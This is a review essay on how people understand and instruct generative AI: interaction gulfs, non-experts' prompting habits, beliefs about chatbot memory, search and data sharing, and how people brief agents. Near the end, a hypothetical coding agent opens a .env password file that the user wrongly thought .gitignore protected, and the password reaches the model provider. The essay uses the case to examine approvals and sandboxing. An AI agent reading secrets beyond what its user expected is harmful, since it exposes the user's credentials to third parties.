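*Interactive AI Alignment* (Terry, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem differently. Its example is a person who asks a coding assistant to "Write a TODO app".

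- The specification gulf concerns what the app should be. The request leaves out the features, the programming language and the kind of device.
- The process gulf concerns how the assistant makes it. It may use methods or software libraries that the person would not have chosen or does not understand.
- The validation gulf concerns whether the result is right. The person may have to check hundreds of lines of code, and understanding them is harder than seeing that the app runs.

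### New gulfs or old ones

Terry and colleagues acknowledge that two of the gulfs they propose are close to the originals. They relate specification to execution and validation to evaluation, and describe process as spanning both.

Pilots encountered the process gulf before programmers who were used to writing every line of code did. When a crew engages VNAV, they set the route and the computer works out the descent. The surprises that follow often come from not knowing how it does so. Norman warned in 1986 that too much automation could leave users watching passively, with no control over which operations took place or how.

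Much of the gulf of envisioning is also part of the gulf of execution. Norman's second stage is forming an intention, and the letter writer in his example began with an intention as vague as "Write a toast for Taylor". Subramonyam and colleagues reply that designers have mostly taken this stage for granted. That criticism of how designers used the theory is fair, but it doesn't require adding another gulf.

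The intentionality gap is the most plausibly new. It resembles the difficulty that Hutchins and colleagues attributed to the task rather than the interface, but task and interface are harder to separate with a chatbot. People often find out what they want by doing the work. The photographer learns how bright the face should be by moving the slider, and a speechwriter learns which story matters by trying to tell it. A chatbot can produce a finished speech before the user has learned which story matters.

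The distinction also changes the remedy. Designers should improve an unclear display, but if the user hasn't decided what she wants, a clearer display of the toast won't help much. A question such as "Who will be listening?" might.

Generative AI also makes trial and error less informative. Moving a slider back restores the old picture, but sending the same prompt again can produce a different one because of sampling. A user who changes a word and gets a better result can't be sure that the word made the difference. Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that chat interfaces can hide this randomness. They treat envisioning as a new challenge alongside Norman's two gulfs, but in Norman's terms, the randomness widens the gulf of evaluation.

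### Is evaluation now the harder part?

Daisaku Sato thinks research on AI-assisted programming has concentrated on how people write prompts and paid too little attention to what they can do with the results. In *Repair as Representational Work*, Sato (2026) examined 18 public accounts by people who had used AI to build software. In two of them, the user received potentially useful help, from another person in one case and from the AI's output in the other, but could not act on it. One of these users received two suggestions from the same reviewer, carried out the one that could go straight into an instruction, and abandoned the one that first required a judgement.

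Two cases are very little evidence, and people wrote these accounts afterwards for their own reasons. Sato offers the pattern only as something worth studying. The collection also includes a clear problem of execution. The founder of a wireframing software company couldn't get the screen he wanted with six written prompts. After he attached a wireframe, a simple drawing of the layout, he got it within two attempts.

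The accounts may also be unreliable about causes. Some people reported that the AI had later undone a correction, and they blamed this on the AI regenerating the work. Sato tested that explanation by giving two current models a requirement, then an unrelated request, and checking whether they still followed the requirement. They did in all 15 trials he could judge, so regeneration alone does not explain the lost corrections. Something else about the original projects, which were much longer than these trials, may have been responsible.

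*Bridging Gulfs in UI Generation through Semantic Guidance* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that the two gulfs make each other worse. Suppose a designer asks for a "professional dashboard" and gets a dark screen. The model may have taken "professional" to mean dark, copied a common style for dashboards, or chosen the colour for no particular reason. The designer doesn't know which, so they can't tell which words to change. The next prompt is partly a guess, and its result is even harder to interpret.

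They base this argument on an earlier study in which people designing screens with AI reported spending more time trying to understand the results than refining them. This is evidence that evaluation matters, but the same people also struggled to find words for what they wanted. The study also concerns screen design, where one prompt leaves many visual choices open. Someone who asks for a short email may have much less to interpret.

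### Bringing back sliders and previews

Several recent tools let people use language for what it does well and direct manipulation for the rest. Park and colleagues built one that turns a prompt into a list of design requirements, from the purpose of the whole product down to individual buttons. The designer can edit the list before generating a screen, then see how the screen reflects each requirement. In a comparative study, people felt more in control and found the effects of changes more predictable. These results do not by themselves show that the designs were better.

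Previews can help with code too. Terry and colleagues describe a spreadsheet system that writes code from a request and then translates the code back into plain-language steps. Users can correct a step and have the system rewrite the code. Users found the steps useful for understanding and fixing the code, which most of them would otherwise have had to trust without checking.

Other tools let people adjust a picture or a prompt by hand. In PromptPaint, which Terry and colleagues also describe, users blend prompts as if mixing colours on a palette. This helps when they want something between two painting styles, which is hard to put into words. DirectGPT lets people manipulate objects directly and turns their actions into prompts.

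Direct manipulation is harder when the product is a system that will go on generating new screens, because a designer can't see every result the way a photographer moving a slider sees the finished picture. In *GUIDE*, Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026) let designers edit sample screens to correct them, and used the edits to adjust how the system would generate and score later ones. In a blind comparison, the study's 12 practitioners preferred the adjusted system's screens to those from a strong alternative. But the designers could inspect only samples, so the app's users may see screens that no designer has checked.

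## Non-experts writing instructions for a language model

Writing instructions for a language model, known as prompting, doesn't require a programming language, so people with no training in AI can do it, though not always well. Writing instructions for a chatbot that will answer strangers is harder than asking a chatbot for one email, because a person can read the email before sending it, while the instructions must also work on messages that nobody has sent yet.

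### Ten people and a cooking chatbot

Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Why Johnny Can't Prompt*, asked ten people who were not AI experts to improve a chatbot that talked users through a recipe. The chatbot ran on a version of GPT-3, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. Participants worked in BotDesigner, the researchers' prototype tool, where they could edit the chatbot's instructions in plain English and talk to it to see the effect. The tool also supported more systematic work, such as collecting conversations, marking the replies that had gone wrong, and checking new instructions against them.

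The participants made little use of this. They typically chatted until they got a reply they didn't like, changed the instructions, and tried again. If the next reply was good, they considered the problem solved and moved on. If it was bad, they sometimes decided that the chatbot could not do what they wanted, even though different wording might have worked.

The non-experts also instructed the chatbot much as they would instruct a person. They told it what to do, but avoided giving it sample conversations to imitate or repeating an instruction, even when the interviewer suggested these methods, which often helped with GPT-3. Between people, repeating an instruction can seem rude, and people rarely give a new colleague a script to show what "be friendlier" means. *Why Johnny can't prompt* lists both these expectations from human instruction and the tendency to overgeneralise as barriers to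 writing good prompts.

The study had ten participants and one task, so it shows that these habits occur but not how common they are. It is also dated, since few people would build a chatbot on GPT-3 today.

### One message that works

Suppose the manager of a swimming pool sets up a chatbot to answer customers. She doesn't want it to give medical advice, so she writes, "If someone asks a medical question, tell them to see a doctor." She tests it by asking whether she can swim with an ear infection. It tells her to see a doctor, and she publishes it.

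The table shows what she might have found with five more messages. The replies are invented.

| The customer | What the manager wants | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|---|
| Asks about swimming with an ear infection | Suggest a doctor | Suggests a doctor |
| Asks when the arthritis class meets | Give the time | Suggests a doctor |
| Has a wart and asks whether to wear a pool sock | Say yes, the pool requires it | Suggests a doctor |
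| Is pregnant and asks how warm the small pool is | Give the temperature | Gives the temperature |
| Writes that a child has swallowed water and can't stop coughing | Say to get the lifeguard now | Suggests a doctor |
| Asks when the pool closes | Give the time | Gives the time |

The instruction fails on half of the six messages, including an emergency. Her only test was biased, because the ear infection was the sort of question she had in mind when she wrote the instruction, and so the message most likely to work. After she rewrites the instruction, she needs to try all six messages again, because a change that fixes the answer about the arthritis class could break the one about the ear infection.

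One try can be misleading, even for a single message. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 198 difficult science questions, asking each question 100 times with each wording. Starting with "Please" or with "I order you" made almost no difference on average. But GPT-4o was right 61 percentage points more often with one of these wordings on one question, and 63 points more often with the other wording on another question. These were the most extreme of 198 comparisons, but the gaps are far too large to be chance. A user who tried both wordings on one such question would have learned a rule about politeness that didn't help with the next question.

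Because a language model's replies are sampled at random, a user can also credit an improvement to a change that did nothing. If a chatbot handles a message correctly 60% of the time, adding "please" after a failure will seem to work 60% of the time even if the word has no effect.

Repeating the same prompt gives some protection against this, but it doesn't show how much the output depends on the wording. *When Stability Fails* (2026) had models pick the 20 most important genes from the same data using two prompts that meant nearly the same thing. For some models the two lists shared almost no genes, even when each prompt gave a very stable list. A scientist who ran one prompt ten times and got the same list could easily have taken the agreement as a sign that the list was right.

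### Which beliefs have become less wrong

The belief that plain instructions are enough is closer to the truth than it was in 2023. Developers now routinely train models to follow instructions, and *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that almost all models with this training were less sensitive to wording than the same models without it. Larger models were less sensitive than smaller ones.

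Leaving out examples also does less harm with some models. *Aging of Prompt Engineering Techniques Across LLM Versions* (Rudyk, Oertel and Hebig, 2026) compares older and newer models from three families on 218 programming tasks. Elaborate prompts, with worked examples or instructions to reason step by step, helped the newer GPT model less than the older one and sometimes made the newer model's code worse. The newer Qwen model still benefited substantially from examples. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so the comparison is better evidence of a trend than of how today's models behave.

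*Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs* (2025) tested sending models the whole prompt twice. A language model reads in order, so it processes the early words without using the later ones. When the prompt is repeated, the model can use the whole first copy to process every word of the second. With reasoning turned off, the doubled prompt did better in 47 of 70 tests and worse in none. With reasoning on, it made little or no difference. The novices' reluctance to repeat themselves is therefore fairly harmless with a model that reasons before answering, though repeating a whole prompt is not quite the same as stressing one instruction.

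Wording still matters in open-ended writing. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), telling a model that it was "world-class" at a task instead of "skilled" produced the better text in 61% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no effect. It did so in 74% of comparisons for essays but only 54% for translations, which could be chance. But *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) found that no small change in wording reliably made forecasts more accurate, and that a few made them less accurate.

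How a prompt is written also matters for smaller models. *RLPE* (2026) trained a fairly small model to write prompts for other models, and on two of three benchmarks its prompts worked better than those of the much larger GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. One prompt can work better than another only if the model receiving it is still sensitive to how people ask. The prompts went mainly to gpt-oss-20b, which is small by current standards, and the gains on some other models were limited.

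No model can follow an instruction that its user left out. A current model would probably give the time of the arthritis class and send the coughing child's parent to the lifeguard, since both follow from common sense, but it would not know that this pool requires swimmers with warts to wear socks. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) similarly argues that newer models may not need carefully chosen examples but can still go wrong when the task is ambiguous or incomplete.

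Professional software developers also leave things out of their prompts. In *Prompt Coach* (2026), their prompts scored about 80 out of 100 for clarity but only about 50 for stating constraints and 53 for covering errors. Years of experience had almost no relation to the overall score (a correlation of 0.11). A language model did the scoring, so the numbers partly reflect the model's criteria for a good prompt. Knowing the subject may help more than general experience with computers. *I Just Need GPT to Refine My Prompts* (2026) studied people using AI tools to design three-dimensional objects and found that professionals' prompts averaged 83 words and casual users' 35. One professional gave the dimensions and position of a single cross brace, which a casual user may not know a table has. Some casual users asked a chatbot to write the prompt for them.

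### Teaching people to prompt

Advice on prompting is easy to find, but many people don't use it. In *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), 16 people used AI assistants to get help with software. Participants called the prompting guidelines "not necessary" because it was faster to keep adjusting their own prompts. Two broke the task into steps, as such guidelines usually recommend, and got the output they wanted.

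A compulsory lesson might reach more people. In *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs*, Tran, Marwan and Price (2026) tested a 45-minute lesson on first-year engineering students, most of whom were not taking a programming course. They randomly assigned whole sessions to one of two lessons and analysed results from 55 students. In seven sessions, students learned to describe a program's input, its output and the rule connecting them, to consider unusual inputs such as an empty list, and to revise failed prompts. They also got a template with blanks for all the main parts of a prompt, including an example. In the other eight sessions, students spent the same time learning to read Python code.

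Before and after the lesson, the students tried eight problems on a website called Promptly. Each problem showed inputs with their outputs, such as the list 1, 2, 3 turning into "abc". The student had to work out the rule and write a prompt that got a language model to write a program for it. The website then ran the program on test cases. Students also rated, from 0 to 10, their confidence in prompting, judging the output and completing such tasks.

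| | Prompting lesson | Code-reading lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Students analysed | 28 | 27 |
| Average score before, out of 8 | 3.7 | 3.6 |
| Average gain in score | 10.8 percentage points | 1.1 percentage points |
| Average gain in confidence, out of 10 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

After adjusting for earlier experience and confidence, Tran and colleagues estimated that the prompting lesson raised scores by about three-quarters of a problem more than the other lesson did. The 95% confidence interval ran from just below zero to about one and a half problems (*p* = 0.056), so the lesson probably helped, but it may have had almost no effect. The difference in confidence was statistically significant (*p* = 0.029).

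Some of the gain may be due to familiarity, since only the prompting group practised on Promptly during the lesson. Students who had learned only to read code also became 2.2 points more confident about working with language models, even though their scores barely changed. Because the website supplied and ran the test cases, the experiment measured how well students could describe a program, but not whether they would think to test one.

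Other courses have had similarly mixed results. In *The Effect of Education in Prompt Engineering*, Bashardoust, Feng and colleagues gave 29 Swiss science journalists a two-hour course in 2024 and had them write social media posts with ChatGPT-3.5 before and after it. The journalists felt more expert afterwards but found the tool less helpful, perhaps because they had learned what it couldn't do. The effect on the quality of their posts was mixed. The study had no untrained group, so practice could account for some of the change. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) found that brief instruction in an introductory programming course left students more confident in their prompting, but their final exam scores were no different from those of other students.

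Designers can also build the lesson into the interface, using a form with a field for each part of the prompt. In a master's thesis at the University of Baltimore, *Effects of UI Abstraction on Non‑Expert Prompting Workflows in Generative AI*, ten non-experts tried three prototypes, ranging from an empty text box to a highly guided form. Some found the empty box more natural and expressive, while others wrote clearer prompts and felt more confident with the form. Ten people are too few to show which design works better, or for whom, and a preference for a form doesn't show that it improves the output. A form with the question "What should the chatbot do in an emergency?" would at least have helped the pool manager.

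### A person to instruct or a program to test

The novices may have made these errors because they wrongly treated the model as a person. This explains well why they avoided examples and repetition, and it may even explain why they tested only once. If a new receptionist handles one awkward question well, the manager can reasonably assume that the receptionist has understood the policy. One success by a language model is weaker evidence, as Vafa and colleagues found when people guessed which questions a model could answer.

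Politeness is poor evidence for this explanation, although Bashardoust and colleagues cite research in which novices wrote "hello" and "thank you" to a model. People can be polite out of habit, just as Norman's calculator users pressed CLEAR even when they knew they didn't need to.

The other explanation is that people don't test systematically, whatever they believe about the machine. Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues compare their participants' struggles to those of non-programmers who program for their own purposes, for instance by writing spreadsheet formulas. Someone writing a formula may be tempted to check it on one row and copy it to the other 500, even though they don't think of the spreadsheet as a person.

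More recent users hold varied beliefs. Seymour, Jenkins and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI*, watched 20 people at a British university use Microsoft's Copilot. Some wrote as much detail as they could because they thought it would bring a more detailed answer, while others kept their prompts short because they thought Copilot missed details in long ones. Only some asked as they would ask a person. Many also expected the same question to get the same answer later if Copilot's sources had not changed. Someone who believes this has no reason to try a prompt twice, so a false belief about the machine can discourage testing even when the user does not think of it as a person.

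Unsystematic trial and error can work very well when a prompt has to succeed only once. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2024) asked 1,893 people to reproduce a picture with an image generator in at least ten attempts. People using the newer DALL-E 3 got closer than people using DALL-E 2. Running the DALL-E 2 users' prompts through DALL-E 3 produced only about half of that improvement. The other half came from people, at all levels of skill, adapting their prompts to the better model. But the participants could see the target picture, so each attempt was a complete test. The pool manager can see only the replies to her own messages. Everyday use of chatbots may teach people to rely on trial and error, which fails them when they write instructions for answering other people's questions.

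Recent data suggest that people now direct models more readily than they check them. Anthropic's *A discussion guide for the AI Fluency Index* reports that about 86% of the Claude conversations Anthropic studied included some refinement, and about 41% included examples of good output, which the 2023 novices had avoided giving. Anthropic's *AI fluency index* found that when people were making something such as a document or a program, they were 13.4 percentage points more likely to give examples than in other conversations, but 3.7 points less likely to check facts. These users were probably early adopters, and as PYMNTS's *Classrooms Turn AI Into a Lesson in Collaboration* notes, chat logs don't show checks that people make elsewhere, such as running the program.

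The best explanation for what the novices wrote is that they treated the model as a person, and they missed the faults in their instructions because they did not test them systematically. The lack of testing is now the more serious problem, because newer models handle instructions written as if for a person much better but can't identify the situations the pool manager forgot. Testing would expose her mistakes whatever beliefs caused them. Better tools may not be enough, though, because BotDesigner supported systematic testing and its users mostly just chatted with their bots. A tool that automatically ran a varied set of messages after every edit and showed the failures would not depend on users' habits. Researchers could give one group this tool and another group a lesson on how language models differ from people, then score both groups' chatbots on messages neither group had seen.

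## Chatbots and agents: beliefs about search, memory and access

A person can write a good prompt and still be wrong about where the answer comes from or where the prompt goes. The GPT-3 chatbot that novices worked on in 2023 took in text and wrote text. Current assistants combine a language model with stored notes, web search and other programs. Users reach all of these through the same text box, so they can easily mistake one for another.

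### What is behind the text box

Suppose a father tells an assistant on Monday that his daughter is allergic to peanuts. On Friday he starts a new conversation and asks it to book a restaurant for her birthday.

| Part of the assistant | What it is | What it does with the allergy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained weights | The numbers that training set, which hold the model's general knowledge | They hold facts about peanut allergies but nothing about his daughter, and chatting does not change them |
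| Current conversation | The text the model receives with each request, up to a fixed limit | It included the allergy on Monday, but Friday's conversation starts without it |
| Saved memory | Notes that the product keeps outside the model and adds to later conversations | It can bring the allergy into Friday's conversation, if the product saved it |
| Web search | A program that fetches pages and adds them to the conversation | It can find a suitable menu, and the search company may receive the word "peanut" |
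| Connected tools | Other services, such as a booking site | They pass the allergy to the restaurant only if the model puts it in the request |
| Permission to act | Settings that determine which actions the software will carry out | It decides whether the assistant can book the table or only suggest one |

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) describes how these parts work together. The model only produces text. The software around it treats some of that text as commands, carries them out, and adds the results to the conversation for the model to read. An agent can repeat this loop many times without waiting for the user.

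If the father writes "Ask me before you book anything", he adds an instruction to the conversation, which the model will probably follow. Disconnecting the booking site removes the assistant's permission to use it, so the assistant cannot book through it, whatever the model writes.

### Looking up and generating

An assistant can answer a factual question from its weights alone, or it can search the web first and answer from what it finds. These are in effect two modes, and the same question can get an outdated answer without search and a current one with it. Lin cites a test in which adding search results improved GPT-4's factual accuracy by 33% to 49%.

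*Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search* (Degachi, Kernan Freire and colleagues, 2025) studied what 16 regular users of generative search chatbots believed about them. Each participant did four search tasks, such as identifying a mushroom, with four versions of a chatbot. All four versions searched the web and passed the results to GPT-4. The first showed only the answer. The second added links to its sources, the third also showed the search query, and the fourth also stated whether the answer was in the source documents.

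Most participants in Degachi and colleagues' study knew that a chatbot uses a statistical model trained on text from the internet, but few could use this to explain a particular answer. One said that the chatbot calculates which word is likely to come next, then said that it finds "corresponding resources in this database" and assembles a response. The second idea is roughly right for the chatbots in the study, which retrieved documents before answering, though Degachi and colleagues treat the two ideas as contradictory. It would be wrong for a chatbot answering from its weights, which are not a database of documents. The participants needed a way to tell whether a chatbot was retrieving documents or answering from its weights.

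Participants liked the links and used them to check answers, but only three, who already knew more about these systems, inferred from the links that the chatbot was searching the web. Some of the others had seen chatbots invent links or add them after writing an answer. In two cases, seeing the search query along with the links helped a participant recognize that the chatbot was searching.

Average satisfaction with the four versions was 5.00, 4.60, 3.38 and 4.33 out of 7. Degachi and colleagues suggest that transparency may make people more aware of a system's faults. However, satisfaction rose again with the most transparent version. Everyone also used the versions in the same order, so tiredness or an earlier bad answer could also explain the decline.

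In *Building Appropriate Mental Models* (2025; summarised in the blog post *Designing Agentic Systems with People in Mind*), Michelle Brachman and colleagues studied a chatbot that could act as an agent. Twenty-four employees of a large international technology company used it to find information. When describing how it worked, 17 talked about search and only nine mentioned ideas such as large language models. The chatbot did search, so the 17 were partly right. But someone who thinks of it only as a search engine may assume that whatever it writes appears in its sources.

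Many of the employees judged answers by simple signs such as length and were highly confident in some wrong answers. Steyvers and colleagues found that length also influenced people's judgments when they read a model's explanations. Both studies of search recruited people familiar with technology, so neither can show how common these beliefs are among the public.

### What the assistant remembers

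*Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) found four views of chatbot memory. Some participants thought it lasted only one conversation. Others thought of it as an extension of the training data, or as a process that actively works on information. Many admitted they did not know how it worked.

Some users believe that a chatbot's memory lasts for only one conversation, which was true of early chatbots and is still true of some products. They may start a new chat when the model gets stuck on a bad instruction. This works if the instruction is only in the conversation. If the product has saved it, the instruction may carry over to the new chat, and the user may blame the model for being stubborn.

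The same belief can affect privacy. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) cites earlier research showing that most users assume sensitive information stays within one chat. Someone who asks about depression in one conversation may not expect that question to influence work advice in another.

Users also do not choose most of what ChatGPT saves. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026) searched for phrases in which people asked ChatGPT to remember something, and found no such request behind 96% of saved memories. The search could have missed indirect requests, but even if it missed half of all requests, 92% of the memories would still have been saved without one. OpenAI's documentation says that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked, but it also describes memories as things users have explicitly asked it to remember.

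Coding agents have more places to keep information. *MemoSync* (2026), which reports interviews with 12 users of coding agents, distinguishes the conversation history, instruction files that the user can edit, and memory that the system manages. A programmer who deletes an old rule from an instruction file may therefore find the agent still following a copy in its memory. *MemoSync* illustrates two versions of the agent, both with a sidebar that shows the memory, so the programmer could at least look for the copy there.

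### Who receives the data

Connected tools also raise the question of which companies receive what a user types. In *Mental Models of Generative AI Chatbot Ecosystems*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had 21 people in the United States work through a hotel booking with two chatbots, using invented personal details. The participants then drew where they thought the information went. Google's Gemini used Google's own hotel service, while OpenAI's ChatGPT used the travel company Expedia.

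The participants had four different models of Gemini's role.

| What they thought Gemini did | Participants |
|---|---|
| Played the main part in the booking and exchanged information with Google | 4 |
| Passed everything to Google, which made the booking | 4 |
| Acted as Google itself, since the two were the same thing | 4 |
| Passed the request directly to the hotel service | 9 |

All 21 described ChatGPT in the last of these ways, with Expedia as the hotel service. They left OpenAI out of the data flow, although it runs the chatbot they were typing into. Someone with this mental model might give ChatGPT a credit card number because they trust Expedia with it.

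Twenty of the participants had privacy concerns about Gemini, and only five about ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues connect the difference to the simpler mental model of ChatGPT, and suggest that the Expedia logo made it easier to see where the data went. But eight of the nine people who had the same simple mental model of Gemini still had privacy concerns, so the simpler model cannot explain most of the difference.

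Google's reputation may explain more, since some participants said the company stores people's data to sell them things. Gemini also appeared to complete the booking itself, while ChatGPT sent people to Expedia to finish. Six participants thought privacy notices were not essential in ChatGPT because it had not asked them for sensitive information.

### Lin's six misconceptions

Lin argues that many mistaken beliefs about language models come from blurring four distinctions:

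- what training taught the model to do, and what the finished product can do
- the whole range of outputs a model could produce, and the one it happened to produce
- information in the weights, in the conversation, and in storage outside the model
- competence at a task, and agency, meaning beliefs, desires and intentions of one's own

He uses them to explain six misconceptions, each of which contains some truth.

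| Misconception | What is true | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Models are just autocomplete | Their basic training is to predict the next piece of text | Later training and tools greatly change what the system can do |
| They give the average of the internet | They learn patterns from a vast amount of text | Prompts and settings affect how ordinary the output is |
| They only copy their training data | They sometimes reproduce passages word for word | Most output recombines patterns from many sources |
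| They remember everything about me, or nothing | Weights stay fixed during use | The product may store information elsewhere |
| Safety training is a removable filter on a neutral model | Some products do have separate filters | Training on human preferences changes the same weights that hold knowledge and skills |
| They think like humans, or understand nothing | They do many tasks well without a human-like mind | Skill does not prove agency, and lack of a human mind does not make the skill trivial |

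Lin argues that it is a mistake to think of a language model as either "just autocomplete" or "a mind like ours". His evidence against the first view includes GeneGPT, a language model connected to genetics databases. It scored 0.83 on a genomics test, while models without such tools scored between 0 and 0.44. A user who knew only that the model predicts text would have no reason to expect this difference.

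Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, who introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots" in 2021, argued that language models put together linguistic forms without reference to meaning. They could accept GeneGPT's score and still deny that it understands genetics. Lin says that models have "functional understanding", which he defines roughly as the ability to use information appropriately across tasks. Good performance is enough to meet that definition, so much of this disagreement is about whether to call this ability "understanding".

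On the other side, Lin cites work such as *Sparks of artificial general intelligence* (2023), by Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues, which took GPT-4's wide range of abilities as an early sign of general intelligence. Lin replies that current models lack the bodies, continuous learning and stable internal state that human-like understanding requires. But he also tells readers to judge the finished product instead of the bare model, and a product with saved memory has some of the continuity that its model lacks. He says outright that these systems are not conscious, yet concludes that his framework does not settle whether they genuinely understand or have agency. The framework is more convincing as a guide to where information is stored than as an argument about minds.

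Someone can also act sensibly without knowing Lin's distinctions. Lin criticises the American Psychological Association for warning authors that the organisation running an AI system will probably have access to what they enter, because the warning ignores differences in how products store data. For an author about to paste in a confidential manuscript, though, the warning is adequate, as some thermostat theories are, because it leads to a safe choice. Lin does not test whether people who learn his distinctions use these systems better.

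### How people brief an agent

People who give an agent hours of work also act on beliefs about its judgement. Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, asked 16 professionals to plan a project lasting several months and write two briefs for it, one for a human colleague and one for an AI, with 20 minutes for each. The briefs for the AI averaged 346 words and those for the human 175.

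The briefs for human colleagues gave a general direction and left the colleague to decide how to proceed. The briefs for AI listed in detail what to produce, where to look and when to stop. A man planning a home renovation listed city departments and other sources for the AI to consult. He would have left these out for a human expert, because he would not hire an expert who didn't know to contact the planning department.

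The participants expected an AI to follow instructions literally and miss their purpose. A software engineer worried that if he told it to "use a database", it would choose a powerful one that was very hard to maintain. Others expected that when something was ambiguous, an AI would pick one interpretation and continue. These experienced users had nearly the opposite habit from the novices using the cooking chatbot, who instructed it much as they would a person.

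Distrust only partly explains the extra length. Participants also gave the AI more material because they thought it could read almost anything without getting tired or offended, whereas a colleague's attention is limited. One imagined several pairs of agents competing on the same project, because she considered their time free. All the participants worked at a large technology company, where employees rarely see what the computing costs.

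Nobody gave these briefs to an agent, so the study shows what participants believed but not whether they were right. The study asked them to imagine an AI based on the best models of the time, including Claude 3.7 and GPT-5. Newer models may need less detail, but a user who always writes very detailed briefs will not find out whether they do.

Many of the briefs told the AI to check in, and one required it to "wait for user approval" of its search criteria before looking for papers. The agent can still fail to follow that instruction if its software lets it search without approval.

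### The file that the agent was not supposed to read

A user can also believe in an access restriction that does not exist. Sanchez and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read files listed in .gitignore, and so accidentally sends sensitive data to another company.

Git is a program that records versions of a project's files, and programmers often use it to share code. The .gitignore file lists files that Git should normally leave out. A common entry is .env, where programmers keep passwords. Listing .env there does not restrict access to it, and most programs that run under the programmer's account can still open it.

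Suppose the programmer asks an agent to find out why her app can't connect to its database. The agent runs on her computer, but its model runs on another company's servers.

1. The agent's software sends her request and some of the code to the model.
2. The model sees that the app gets its password from .env, and writes a command to open that file.
3. The software runs the command on her computer. Git plays no part in this, so .gitignore has no effect.
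4. The software adds the contents of .env to the conversation and sends it to the model.

The password leaves her computer in the fourth step, even if the agent never mentions it while fixing the fault. Git still keeps the password out of the code she shares, so the place she would normally check looks fine. Deleting the conversation may not remove every copy, so the safe response is to change the password.

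Her belief is true of Git, but she has applied it to a different program. She may have seen evidence for it, because some search tools skip files listed in .gitignore. An agent using one of these tools could miss .env when searching the project for "password" but still open it by name later.

She could test the belief by putting a made-up word in a harmless file, adding the file to .gitignore, and asking the agent to read it. If the agent reports the word, she was wrong. If it refuses, she has learned only that the model declined this time, because the software might still have let it read the file. She could protect the real file by running the agent in an environment that does not contain it. Blocking the agent's file-reading tool may not be enough if the agent can also run a program that prints the file.

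### How many steps to show

If the agent had displayed "Reading .env" and waited for approval, the user could have corrected her belief before any harm was done. People seem to want this kind of information. In Brachman and colleagues' study, 16 of the 24 employees wanted more detail about the chatbot's logic and reasoning, although only 11 of those 16 opened the details when they were available.

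But a long task may have hundreds of steps. At five seconds each, 300 approvals would take the programmer 25 minutes, and she may well be clicking without reading by the time .env comes up. Drivers who received a hands-off warning every few miles similarly seem to have treated it as routine. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), people generally managed to complete simple tasks with agents, but the agents overwhelmed them with communication. Petridis and colleagues' participants wanted check-ins to keep up with the AI but did not want to manage it constantly.

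Petridis and colleagues suggest that the user and the agent agree beforehand on when to check in, such as at a milestone or when something is ambiguous. They also propose a test run on a small version of the task, so that people can notice problems they would not have thought to mention. A test run with fake passwords could show the programmer that the agent opens .env.

Another option is to adjust the display to each user. *Investigating the effect of Mental Models in User Interaction* (2024) found that more conversations succeeded when a dialogue system adapted to users' mental models. Adapting this way would be difficult with .gitignore, because a programmer who assumes it protects files has no reason to say so.

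When the programmer gets this information should therefore depend on what the agent is about to do. She can review most edits to her code afterwards, because Git lets her restore the versions it has recorded. But she needs to know about .env before the agent opens it, because reading a log an hour later cannot make the password secret again.
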